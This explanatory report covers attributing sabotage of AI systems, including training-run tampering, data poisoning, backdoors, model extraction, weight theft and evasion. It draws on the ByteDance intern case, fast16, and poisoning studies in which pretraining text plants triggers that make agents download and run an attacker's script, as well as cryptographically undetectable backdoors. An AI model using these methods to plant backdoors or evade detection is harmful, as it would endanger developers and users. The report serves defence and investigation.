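# Attribution problems in AI sabotage: telling poisoned models, stolen weights and evasive inputs from ordinary failures

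## What must be shown before an attack can be attributed

In computer security, attributing an attack means establishing that someone caused the harm deliberately, how they did it, who they were and whom they were acting for. A government needs to establish this before it can punish an attacker, and a company needs to before it can dismiss or sue someone. Investigators have decades of practice with network break-ins. Attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems are harder to attribute, because many of the failures an attacker can cause also happen without one.

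Suppose a company trains a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A program shows the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. This process is called a training run, and a large one can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. When the run ends, the model scores well below what the company expected from its smaller models. The cause could be a bug in the code that feeds in the data, chips that returned wrong results, a method that worked at small scale but failed at a large one, or deliberate sabotage. The company has to decide what to look for, and searching for a bug conflicts with searching for a saboteur. Engineers find a bug fastest when everyone can see everything and talk freely. To find a saboteur, the company has to restrict access, preserve the logs and keep its suspicions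 from the team, since the saboteur may be on it.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). Unverified posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had planted code in a cluster of chips, caused up to $10 million in damage and then sat in meetings about the trouble "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models had not been harmed. It also sued the intern, demanding 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology for tampering in June and July, which it blamed on the intern's anger over how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

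### Six questions

An accusation like ByteDance's bundles together answers to six questions, and it can fail on any of them.

1. Did something abnormal happen? A weak result is abnormal only against a forecast, and the forecast may have been the mistake.
2. Was it deliberate? Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts among insider threats both people who sabotage systems or code and well-meaning people who make damaging errors. Both kinds of insider have the same access, and the faulty line of code may be identical.
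3. How was it done? The answer is a mechanism, such as an altered setting, a batch of corrupted data or a stolen password.
4. Who did it? Analysts work with two grades of answer. Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, separates the grouping of related activity under an invented name, such as "Sandworm", from "true attribution" to a person, an organisation or a state.
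5. For whom? A state can hand the work to agents outside government, and *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats this delegation as a particular obstacle to bringing the sponsor to justice. An insider, too, may act out of a grudge or for a state that recruited them.
6. Can the victim show it to others? A court or an allied government will want evidence, and the victim may hold some that it cannot release without exposing how it got it.

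In its complaint, ByteDance offered answers to the first five of the six questions and left the last to a Beijing court. It alleged that a former intern, acting on a private grievance and without a sponsor, maliciously tampered with code and disrupted a project. Because the suspect had worked there, the company had access to the person, the machines and the records. A developer that suspects a foreign government has far less to work with. Doubt about any of the six also weakens a threat of punishment, since the attacker can expect the victim to hesitate.

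### How investigators attribute an intrusion

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how investigators of a conventional break-in reduce uncertainty by degrees, on three levels. They reject the idea that a case is either solvable or hopeless.

The tactical level concerns how the attack worked. An investigation usually starts from an "indicator of compromise", a technical trace of malicious activity. It may be an internet address, a program whose computed signature matches known malware, or a pattern of behaviour such as a run of deceptive emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote logins. Analysts then look at how the intruder got in, which servers they used and what habits appear in the data. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, part of its evidence was that their control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and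 at weekends, Shanghai time. Such patterns are easy to fake, so investigators use them to corroborate an existing suspicion.

At the operational level, analysts ask what kind of operation took place and what kind of attacker could mount it. They combine the technical findings with other information and compare competing hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Its makers needed hard-to-get details of the machinery and centrifuges of the same model for testing. Analysts can therefore rule out private groups and most governments without finding a name in the code.

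At the strategic level, senior officials consider who was responsible and why. They question the analysts' conclusions, weigh the damage and the political context, and choose a response. Conclusions at this level tend to be less certain than those at lower levels, because investigators can learn from a log file how an intruder entered but seldom why. They therefore turn to other sources. In the Moonlight Maze case, a series of intrusions into American defence and research networks that came to light in 1998, investigators tied the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence only after using intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings. Companies train most of the leading AI models, and few companies can gather evidence of this kind.

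Rid and Buchanan also treat communication as part of attribution. They contrast a 2012 speech, in which the US defense secretary only hinted that Iran had attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco, with the 2014 indictment, which was more credible because it named officers, victims and dates. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, observes that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. The quality of an attribution still depends on scarce skills, time and how careful the attacker was.

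Of the six questions, the three levels cover how the attack was carried out, who did it and for whom, and communication covers showing this to others. The other two, whether anything abnormal happened and whether it was deliberate, get much less attention because the indicator of compromise has usually settled both before the investigation begins.

### Why a spoiled model is harder to recognise than a break-in

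Nearly every attacker, except one who only floods a server with requests, has to run code on a machine without permission. Once a defender finds that code, such as password-stealing software, an innocent explanation is unlikely. The defender knows that a hostile person was there, though the person's intent may still be unclear. In one of Rid and Buchanan's examples, a small power cut might be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger or a mistake by a spy who was only looking around.

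Many attacks on models involve no unauthorized access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker with no inside knowledge can work through the interfaces meant for normal use. Someone trying to corrupt training data can publish a web page and wait for the developer's software to collect it. The developer also has no clean original for comparison. Nobody knows what weights an untampered run would have produced, and two untampered runs with different random starting points end in different weights.

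Symptoms alone don't distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure either. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers shifting from classic aims, such as gaining higher privileges and moving through a network, towards slowing an AI system down, flooding it with false alarms or lowering its accuracy. Ordinary faults can cause all three. NIST's taxonomy excludes inaccuracy and other failures that come from design flaws, so it helps distinguish one kind of attack from another but not attacks from faults.

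Conventional sabotage can also look like ordinary failure. Stuxnet wore out centrifuges over months or years, and centrifuges also break on their own. Researchers found its main version in July 2010 and later traced the earliest back to November 2005. Attacks on AI can also leave the same traces as conventional intrusions, since Smith and Ingram note that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find ordinary hacking more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. A developer with a disappointing model should therefore look for signs of intrusion early. Finding them would make sabotage much more plausible, but finding none would prove little, since an insider is allowed to be on the system. Even an odd trace may leave sabotage improbable if bugs are far more common than saboteurs.

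### The attacks and what they resemble

Four kinds of attack matter here, each with an innocent double.

Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the training process so that the finished model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might relabel thousands of harmless emails as spam in a spam filter's training data, and the result would look like careless labelling. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which a model read stop signs correctly but classified one with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Models also learn accidental associations from data nobody has tampered with, so a backdoor can be mistaken for one.

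Extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by sending it queries and using the answers. The queries go through the model's API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software use a model on the owner's computers without receiving the weights. A rival might submit a million mathematics problems and train its own model on the worked solutions, but a tutoring company with a million pupils would send much the same traffic.

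Weight theft means copying the file that holds a model's weights, which lets the thief run the model without the owner. An engineer might copy the file to a private server the week before leaving for a competitor. On the network, this looks like a routine backup, and if a similar model later appears elsewhere, the similarity may come from similar training. NIST leaves attacks on the computers that host a model to ordinary cybersecurity, and a break-in to steal weights is such an attack. The usual indicators of compromise are most likely to exist in this case.

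In evasion, the attacker gives a finished model an input crafted to make it err. NIST cites researchers who misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Snow or graffiti could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and such a rare but innocent input is called an edge case.

| Attack | Innocent event it resembles | Effect on the victim's system |
|---|---|---|
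| Poisoning that weakens the model | A bug, faulty chips or bad data in a training run | Damaged |
| Poisoning that plants a backdoor | An accidental association learned from honest data | Damaged, but only when the trigger appears |
| Extraction | Heavy use by a legitimate customer | Keeps working |
| Weight theft | A routine file transfer; later, an independently trained model that behaves alike | Keeps working |
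| Evasion | An edge case | Fails on the crafted input; weights unchanged |

Evasion and poisoning can overlap in practice. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a typical system in which data from daily operation is used for further training. An input sent to fool the model today may then enter its training data next month and poison it, whether or not the sender planned that.

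Machine-learning researchers also use "attribution" to mean identifying the training examples that most influenced a given output, such as the documents that led a chatbot to give the wrong date for a battle. In a poisoning case, this technique, called training-data attribution, could help investigators find the data behind a suspicious behaviour. It would not establish who wrote that data or whether the author was malicious or mistaken.

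### Sabotage and theft

NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its integrity so that it performs wrongly, and compromising privacy by leaking restricted information. It classes model extraction as a privacy attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues link eleven types of attack to nearly the same three categories, with confidentiality in place of privacy. Sabotage is an attack on availability or integrity, in which the victim's system stops working properly. Evasion counts as sabotage even though it leaves the model file unchanged. Stealing or copying a model breaches confidentiality but doesn't affect how the system works.

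Investigations of sabotage and theft start from different evidence. Rid and Buchanan offer a rule of thumb that saboteurs try to do as much direct damage as possible, openly or in secret, while those who collect information avoid doing any so that they can keep collecting. Sabotage therefore leaves a developer with a spoiled training run and no known cause. If its model has been copied instead, the developer may see no symptoms, because the model still serves customers as well as before, and has to learn of the theft from access logs or from a rival's product that behaves too much like its own. The thief has to use the copy to profit from it, which gives investigators a lead they lack after a spoiled run, when every competitor benefits and none holds anything taken from the developer.

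Some saboteurs have as much reason to hide as a thief. If sabotage crashes a training run, the developer can restart from a saved copy of the weights within days. If it only makes the model slightly worse, the developer may accept the result and build the next model on the same data and code, so that both models are damaged.

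## Sabotaged training runs and ordinary training failures

Large training runs break down several times a day without anyone attacking them, so a developer that suspects sabotage has to distinguish it from frequent accidental faults.

### How a run fails without an enemy

The best-known figures on training interruptions come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic). Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 419 of these were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its engineers had to intervene heavily only three times because software handled the rest.

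The GPUs in a run work in lockstep. Each processes its share of the data, and all of them then pool their corrections to the weights before any can continue, so one failed GPU can stop the whole job. Engineers replace the machine and restart from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in progress. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on only 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, the equivalent rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, so Meta's machines seem to have become more reliable. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and *From Detection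 to Recovery* (2026) repeats an estimate of roughly 30 minutes.

Salpekar and colleagues also sort the interruptions on the 32,000 GPUs by cause. Faults in the GPUs' memory account for 22.9%, the largest share, and software bugs for 7.1%. Only 1% have no known cause, but some of the listed causes are symptoms, so sabotage could also be behind interruptions that have a label. A "watchdog timeout", 9% of the total, means that machines stopped responding to each other and a timer ran out, and "system reboot" doesn't specify why the system rebooted.

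Some faults damage the model without stopping the training run, which makes them harder to notice than an interruption. To catch them, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and should fall as training goes on. A sudden jump in the loss, called a loss spike, can be caused by a batch of strange data, a coding error or a badly chosen hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose rather than one the model learns. If they set the learning rate too high, for instance, each correction overshoots. Trials on small models don't catch all of these problems. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes code errors that no small-scale test had revealed.

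Hardware can also spoil a model through silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta traced to this kind of corruption during the Llama 3 run, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Because the GPUs combine their corrections to the model, one wrong number spreads to all of them, and its origin becomes hard to find. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers came from seven machines, and tracing a cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

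At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. In about one incident in nine, the job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers without a clear error signal. They also examined a month of failures in the largest jobs and found that the same symptom could come from different sources. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from code written by the model's engineers and 21 from the infrastructure, meaning the underlying machines and systems. Of 26 hung jobs, 5 came from the engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure. The classification has only those two categories, so a fault planted by an engineer would be counted as a coding error.

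Operators often don't look for the cause of a failure. ByteDance's recovery system prioritizes fast isolation over exact diagnosis, and will remove a whole group of machines rather than leave thousands of GPUs idle while engineers find the bad one. A plain restart fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 of its large jobs, and *Leto* (2026) cites another study, on 256 GPUs, in which restarts fixed 73%. Speed matters even more on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional restart on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures. Putting recovery before diagnosis makes commercial sense, but operators may never investigate sabotage if the faults it causes disappear on restart.

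### What a suspicious loss curve proves

Whether a strange result points to sabotage depends on how common sabotage is to begin with. Nobody has measured that, so every number in this calculation is illustrative. Say that attackers sabotage 1 training run in 1,000. Say also that a suspicious loss curve, with spikes or a plateau that the engineers can't explain, appears in 80% of sabotaged runs and 10% of clean ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

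P(sabotage | suspicious curve) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.008

If 100 of 100,000 training runs are sabotaged, a run with the suspicious curve has only about a 0.8% chance of being one of them, even though the curve is eight times as common in sabotaged runs. The curve appears in 80 of the sabotaged runs, but also in 9,990 of the 99,900 clean ones.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, and each new finding multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding occurs in sabotaged runs divided by how often it occurs in clean ones. The curve's ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 999. To reach even odds, the developer needs more evidence with a combined ratio of about 125.

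| Evidence, added in order | Frequency in sabotaged runs | Frequency in clean runs | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.1% |
| Suspicious loss curve | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |
| A change to the training code that bypassed review | 50% | 1% | 29% |
| Deleted log entries covering that change | 20% | 0.2% | 98% |

The frequencies in each row apply to runs that already show everything in the rows above it. Without that condition, a developer could count a loss spike and a batch of invalid numbers as two separate clues when one bad chip had produced both. Deleted log entries raise the probability of sabotage the most because almost no clean run has them, even though four in five saboteurs in this example don't delete any. Evidence can also lower the probability. If engineers find a defective chip, and such chips turn up in 60% of clean runs with a suspicious curve but only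 5% of sabotaged ones, the probability falls from 0.8% to about 0.07%, which is lower than it was before anyone saw the curve.

The starting rate of 1 in 1,000 is one of two especially unreliable inputs. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider state sabotage of models unlikely at current levels of capability but plausible in the near future, once AI becomes central to weapons. Banerjee adds in a separate essay that the public record may be misleading, because victims are reluctant to admit sabotage and the most successful operations stay unknown. A developer with good reason to think that a hostile government is targeting it might start from 1 in 50, and the same loss curve would then mean a 14% chance of sabotage.

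The attacker partly controls the other input, the 80%. ByteDance's monitoring, for example, treats a fivefold rise in the loss as a sign of a fault, and a saboteur who knows the threshold can stay under it. If sabotaged runs look suspicious no more often than clean ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the loss curve doesn't help distinguish them.

### The accusation at ByteDance

ByteDance says it found a saboteur, an intern it dismissed in August 2024. TechNode reported that the intern was a doctoral student on a research project in the company's commercialisation technology team. ByteDance said its official projects and other business were unaffected. It publicly confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*.

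ByteDance places the alleged tampering in June and July, so colleagues could have blamed bugs for at most three months before the dismissal. According to the unverified posts, he sat in on meetings about the problem, which implies that colleagues spent part of that time looking for an ordinary fault. It is unclear how the company identified him.

The ability and access of the intern ByteDance sued would not have exposed him. Yicai reported in *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award* that a paper with him as first author won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University. A researcher like that has good reason to modify training code, so an investigator can't treat those changes alone as evidence against him.

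ByteDance sued the intern in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, seeking 20,000 yuan in expenses on top of the 8 million in damages. Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim of this size against an intern is unusual, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). By the end of November 2024 the court had accepted the suit but had not yet heard it. Acceptance doesn't mean that a court believes the claim, and ByteDance's allegation of deliberate tampering was still untested.

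### Sabotage built to pass for failure

The clearest precedents for sabotage disguised as ordinary trouble come from operations against nuclear programmes. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* reports that an early version of Stuxnet manipulated valves on the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant to raise the pressure inside them. The program also fed the operators false readings, so that the machines seemed to be running normally. Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) says that Stuxnet's makers wanted gradual damage whose cause engineers could not identify, and that the program went undetected for three years. It was discovered because it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash, not because of the broken centrifuges.

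Another program, fast16, is closer to a sabotaged training run because it attacked calculations. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a hidden component, dating from 2005, that altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, to make it give wrong results. A later analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, identifies two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, both of which can simulate explosions. The malware acted only once the material in a simulation reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. It then gradually lowered the calculated pressure. An engineer would have concluded that the design had failed, though the true figures might have shown success.

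The physicist David Albright told Zetter that the engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in their graphs if the error was only 1 to 5%. How they reacted is unknown. Symantec found that the malware contained code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the software and gone back to an earlier release, which the attackers then targeted as well.

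SentinelOne notes that checking the calculation on a separate system would have exposed fast16. The malware therefore copied itself to other machines on the same network, so an engineer who repeated the work on one of them would have got the same wrong answer.

Researchers attributed fast16 about twenty years late, and the attribution still rests largely on circumstantial evidence. The program's name appears in a US National Security Agency file, leaked in 2017, that listed software the agency's operators should leave alone on a target's computer. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly the work of a state and probably American, and Zetter writes that the US, Israel or another ally likely made it. Albright points to Iran as the target without excluding North Korea or Syria. SentinelOne dates fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zetter disputes this because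 Stuxnet was already in development in 2005. No known investigation by the victim identified the makers or the target.

### Records that separate the explanations

Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to detect that someone has degraded a model, because developers monitor performance and run benchmarks. Banerjee qualifies this in his essay, noting that some damage lowers a model's usefulness without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a lower score may not reveal where the damage came from. He also suspects that developers in a hurry skip the checks. Explaining why a model is weak depends on records that someone kept before anyone suspected sabotage. The report concentrates on poisoned data and excludes bugs that an attacker slips into the training infrastructure, though it calls such attacks quite plausible. The ByteDance intern is accused of roughly this kind of attack, and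 several of the report's proposals would help there too.

A tamper-evident log is one such record. In a common design, each entry carries a code computed from the entry before it, so if someone rewrites an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage and approval of dataset changes by more than one person. At ByteDance, such a log would have shown which account altered which file in June and July, and whether the failures began after those changes and stopped when someone reversed them. The system that Wan and colleagues describe already records code changes in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce them.

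An insider can still use a colleague's account or hide a harmful change among the many legitimate ones. Engineers on ByteDance's platform manually stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data. A daily pattern in the log would also be weak evidence. Investigators of network intrusions look for an attacker's working hours, but the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

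Signatures tie a file to the person who approved it. The signer uses a secret key to produce a mark that no one else can make, and a cluster can refuse to run code without one. If ByteDance had enforced this, its machines would have rejected any change the intern had no authority to make, or the change would have carried his signature or a reviewer's. Banerjee and Aarne also propose that developers sign each checkpoint, which guards against an attacker who replaces the finished weights. But weights change constantly during training, so between two checkpoints there is no fixed original to compare them with. A full record of every step, with the weights before and after, the data and the random choices, would solve this, but it needs too much storage to be practical for now. Signatures on stored files would also have missed fast16's changes, because it altered the program as it loaded from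 disk into memory. An insider can also sign a harmful change openly, as long as it looks like a mistake.

Rerunning part of the computation is most useful for telling faulty chips from faulty code. If the same code and data give a good result on other machines, the original hardware is probably at fault. If the bad result recurs, engineers can restore an older version of the code and see whether the problem goes away. Meta uses a similar method to find chips that silently corrupt data. It fixes the order of the data, switches off optimisations that make results vary and compares the checkpoints from repeated runs. ByteDance's engineers divide the machines into groups in two different ways and rerun a reduced version of the job on each group. The faulty machine is the one in a failing group both times.

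Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. The problem looks manageable for short stretches of training, since ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps after a planned restart and check that the loss matches bit for bit. In the case of the intern's alleged changes, a rerun would probably have ruled out the chips as the cause and traced the problem to the code within days, and investigators could then have used the log to identify who changed it.

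An insider could evade these methods by tampering with the code on every machine. The methods look for a machine whose results differ from the others, but the tampered code would produce the same wrong answer everywhere, as fast16 did across a network. The comparison therefore needs separate machines and a copy of the code that the suspect team can't change. A saboteur can also limit the damage to certain conditions. Fast16 acted only in full-scale simulations, and a fault that appears only in a full-size model would not show up in a smaller rerun.

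It also matters who investigates. When reverting to older code fixes a failure at ByteDance, the system flags the recent changes as the cause, and the teams responsible for them review their own work while training continues. That would alert a saboteur on the team, so someone outside it has to hold the logs and signing records.

Even complete records leave intent unclear, because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce the same signed change, log entry and rerun result. Investigators would have to look for a pattern, such as repeated errors that all hurt one project, or changes that their author quietly reverses before a review. An insider who deliberately introduces a single plausible error leaves no such pattern.

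## Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Unlike an insider, who needs access to a developer's code, someone who poisons training data may need only a web page. This is because most of a language model's training text comes from crawlers, programs that collect pages from the public web.

Poisoning that only weakens a model lowers its test scores, but ordinary faults do too, so low scores alone don't show sabotage. A backdoor has fewer innocent explanations, since an honest dataset is unlikely to teach a model to run a stranger's program whenever it reads a certain phrase. But the developer may never see this behavior, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company,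 so that the developer's tests don't activate it.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on poisoned web text assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), that share is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

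The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

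Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model with the resulting backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

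The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when there were 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so twenty times as much clean text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

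The gibberish is harmless, and anyone who triggered it would notice. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched a model's output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Today's leading models are thought to have many more than 13 billion parameters.

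### Experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and did include post-training. They built agents that carry out a user's request by issuing commands to a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, which in practice comes from the web, and kept the three later stages clean. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the same backdoor could copy files one week and delete them the next.

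Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents, so that an agent would issue a malicious command when its input contained one of two triggers. The first was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a computer at that company might well contain already. When a request included such a path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests, and in about half of all single attempts. The rare string worked on 10.5% of requests. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

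All five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents scored 0%. This doesn't refute the earlier study by Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Hu and colleagues used documents of about 200 tokens, so 250 of them hold roughly an eighth as much text. The behaviour was also more complicated and had to survive post-training. With 2,500 documents, one model issued the command on 1.4% of requests that contained the rare string. Another, with 50,000, did so on only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise because they ran each setting once.

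The minimum number of poisoned examples also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in German when the user was called Michael, but 400 were not enough. The model processed 128 examples between weight updates, and the threshold appears to shift with this batch size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data varies with its size and how far training has progressed.

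Later training also has inconsistent effects. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But the same kind of training left the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining almost unchanged. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as evidence that the number of poisoned documents needn't grow with the dataset, not as a threshold that holds for every backdoor.

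### Why a small number matters for tracing

An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Placing that many would take many accounts or websites, which could leave patterns for investigators to find. But one person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or have a chatbot write them in an afternoon. Analysts of Stuxnet could rule out most suspects because few organisations had the means to build it. Investigators of a poisoned model could not narrow the field this way if a student and an intelligence service could both have done the work.

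A small number of poisoned documents is also hard to find by inspection. If the training set holds 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of coming across any of the 250.

The search gets much easier once someone has seen the backdoor work. Every poisoned document in the 2025 study contains the exact trigger, so a text search would find them all. The file-path trigger is harder to search for, because harmless documents may contain such paths too and the backdoor also responds to paths that were never in the poisoned text. But the poisoned documents also contain the address of the attacker's server, so a search for that address would find them, and the server is an ordinary lead for investigators of network intrusions. Attackers may be able to avoid even this through indirect poisoning, described in work that Souly and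 colleagues cite, in which a model learns a response to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training data.

Any such search depends on the developer having kept the data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that enters training. Its author suspects that the leading companies audit only finished models. If so, an attacker who slips in an unrecorded file may leave investigators nothing to search.

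### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer may not be able to find a backdoor by examining the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape every efficient test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then charges applicants to learn how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

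"Undetectable" has an exact meaning in the proof. Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one h′, and let D be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in polynomial time (roughly, in a practical amount of time even for large models), the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. Such a test raises the alarm about equally often on clean and backdoored models, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and tells the investigator nothing.

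Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of the result. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from these functions. The malicious trainer adds a signature checker to the model that overrides its answer whenever one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature and so never sees an override. Someone who could read the model's internals might still spot the checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

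In the white-box version, the tester has the weights and the training data as well. The proof covers much simpler models, and the main example computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input. The trainer draws the directions gᵢ and shifts bᵢ at random at the start and never changes them, so the model learns only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws the directions so that each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the total, so the model reverses its decision. To anyone without s, the directions look like ordinary random ones. Anyone who could efficiently tell the difference could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. Cryptographers believe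 these problems are infeasible to solve and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

The result shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but the attacker has to be the trainer, because the method depends on controlling the random numbers or the structure of the model. Someone who posts poisoned documents online controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, since researchers have methods for finding the statistical traces that poison leaves in a model.

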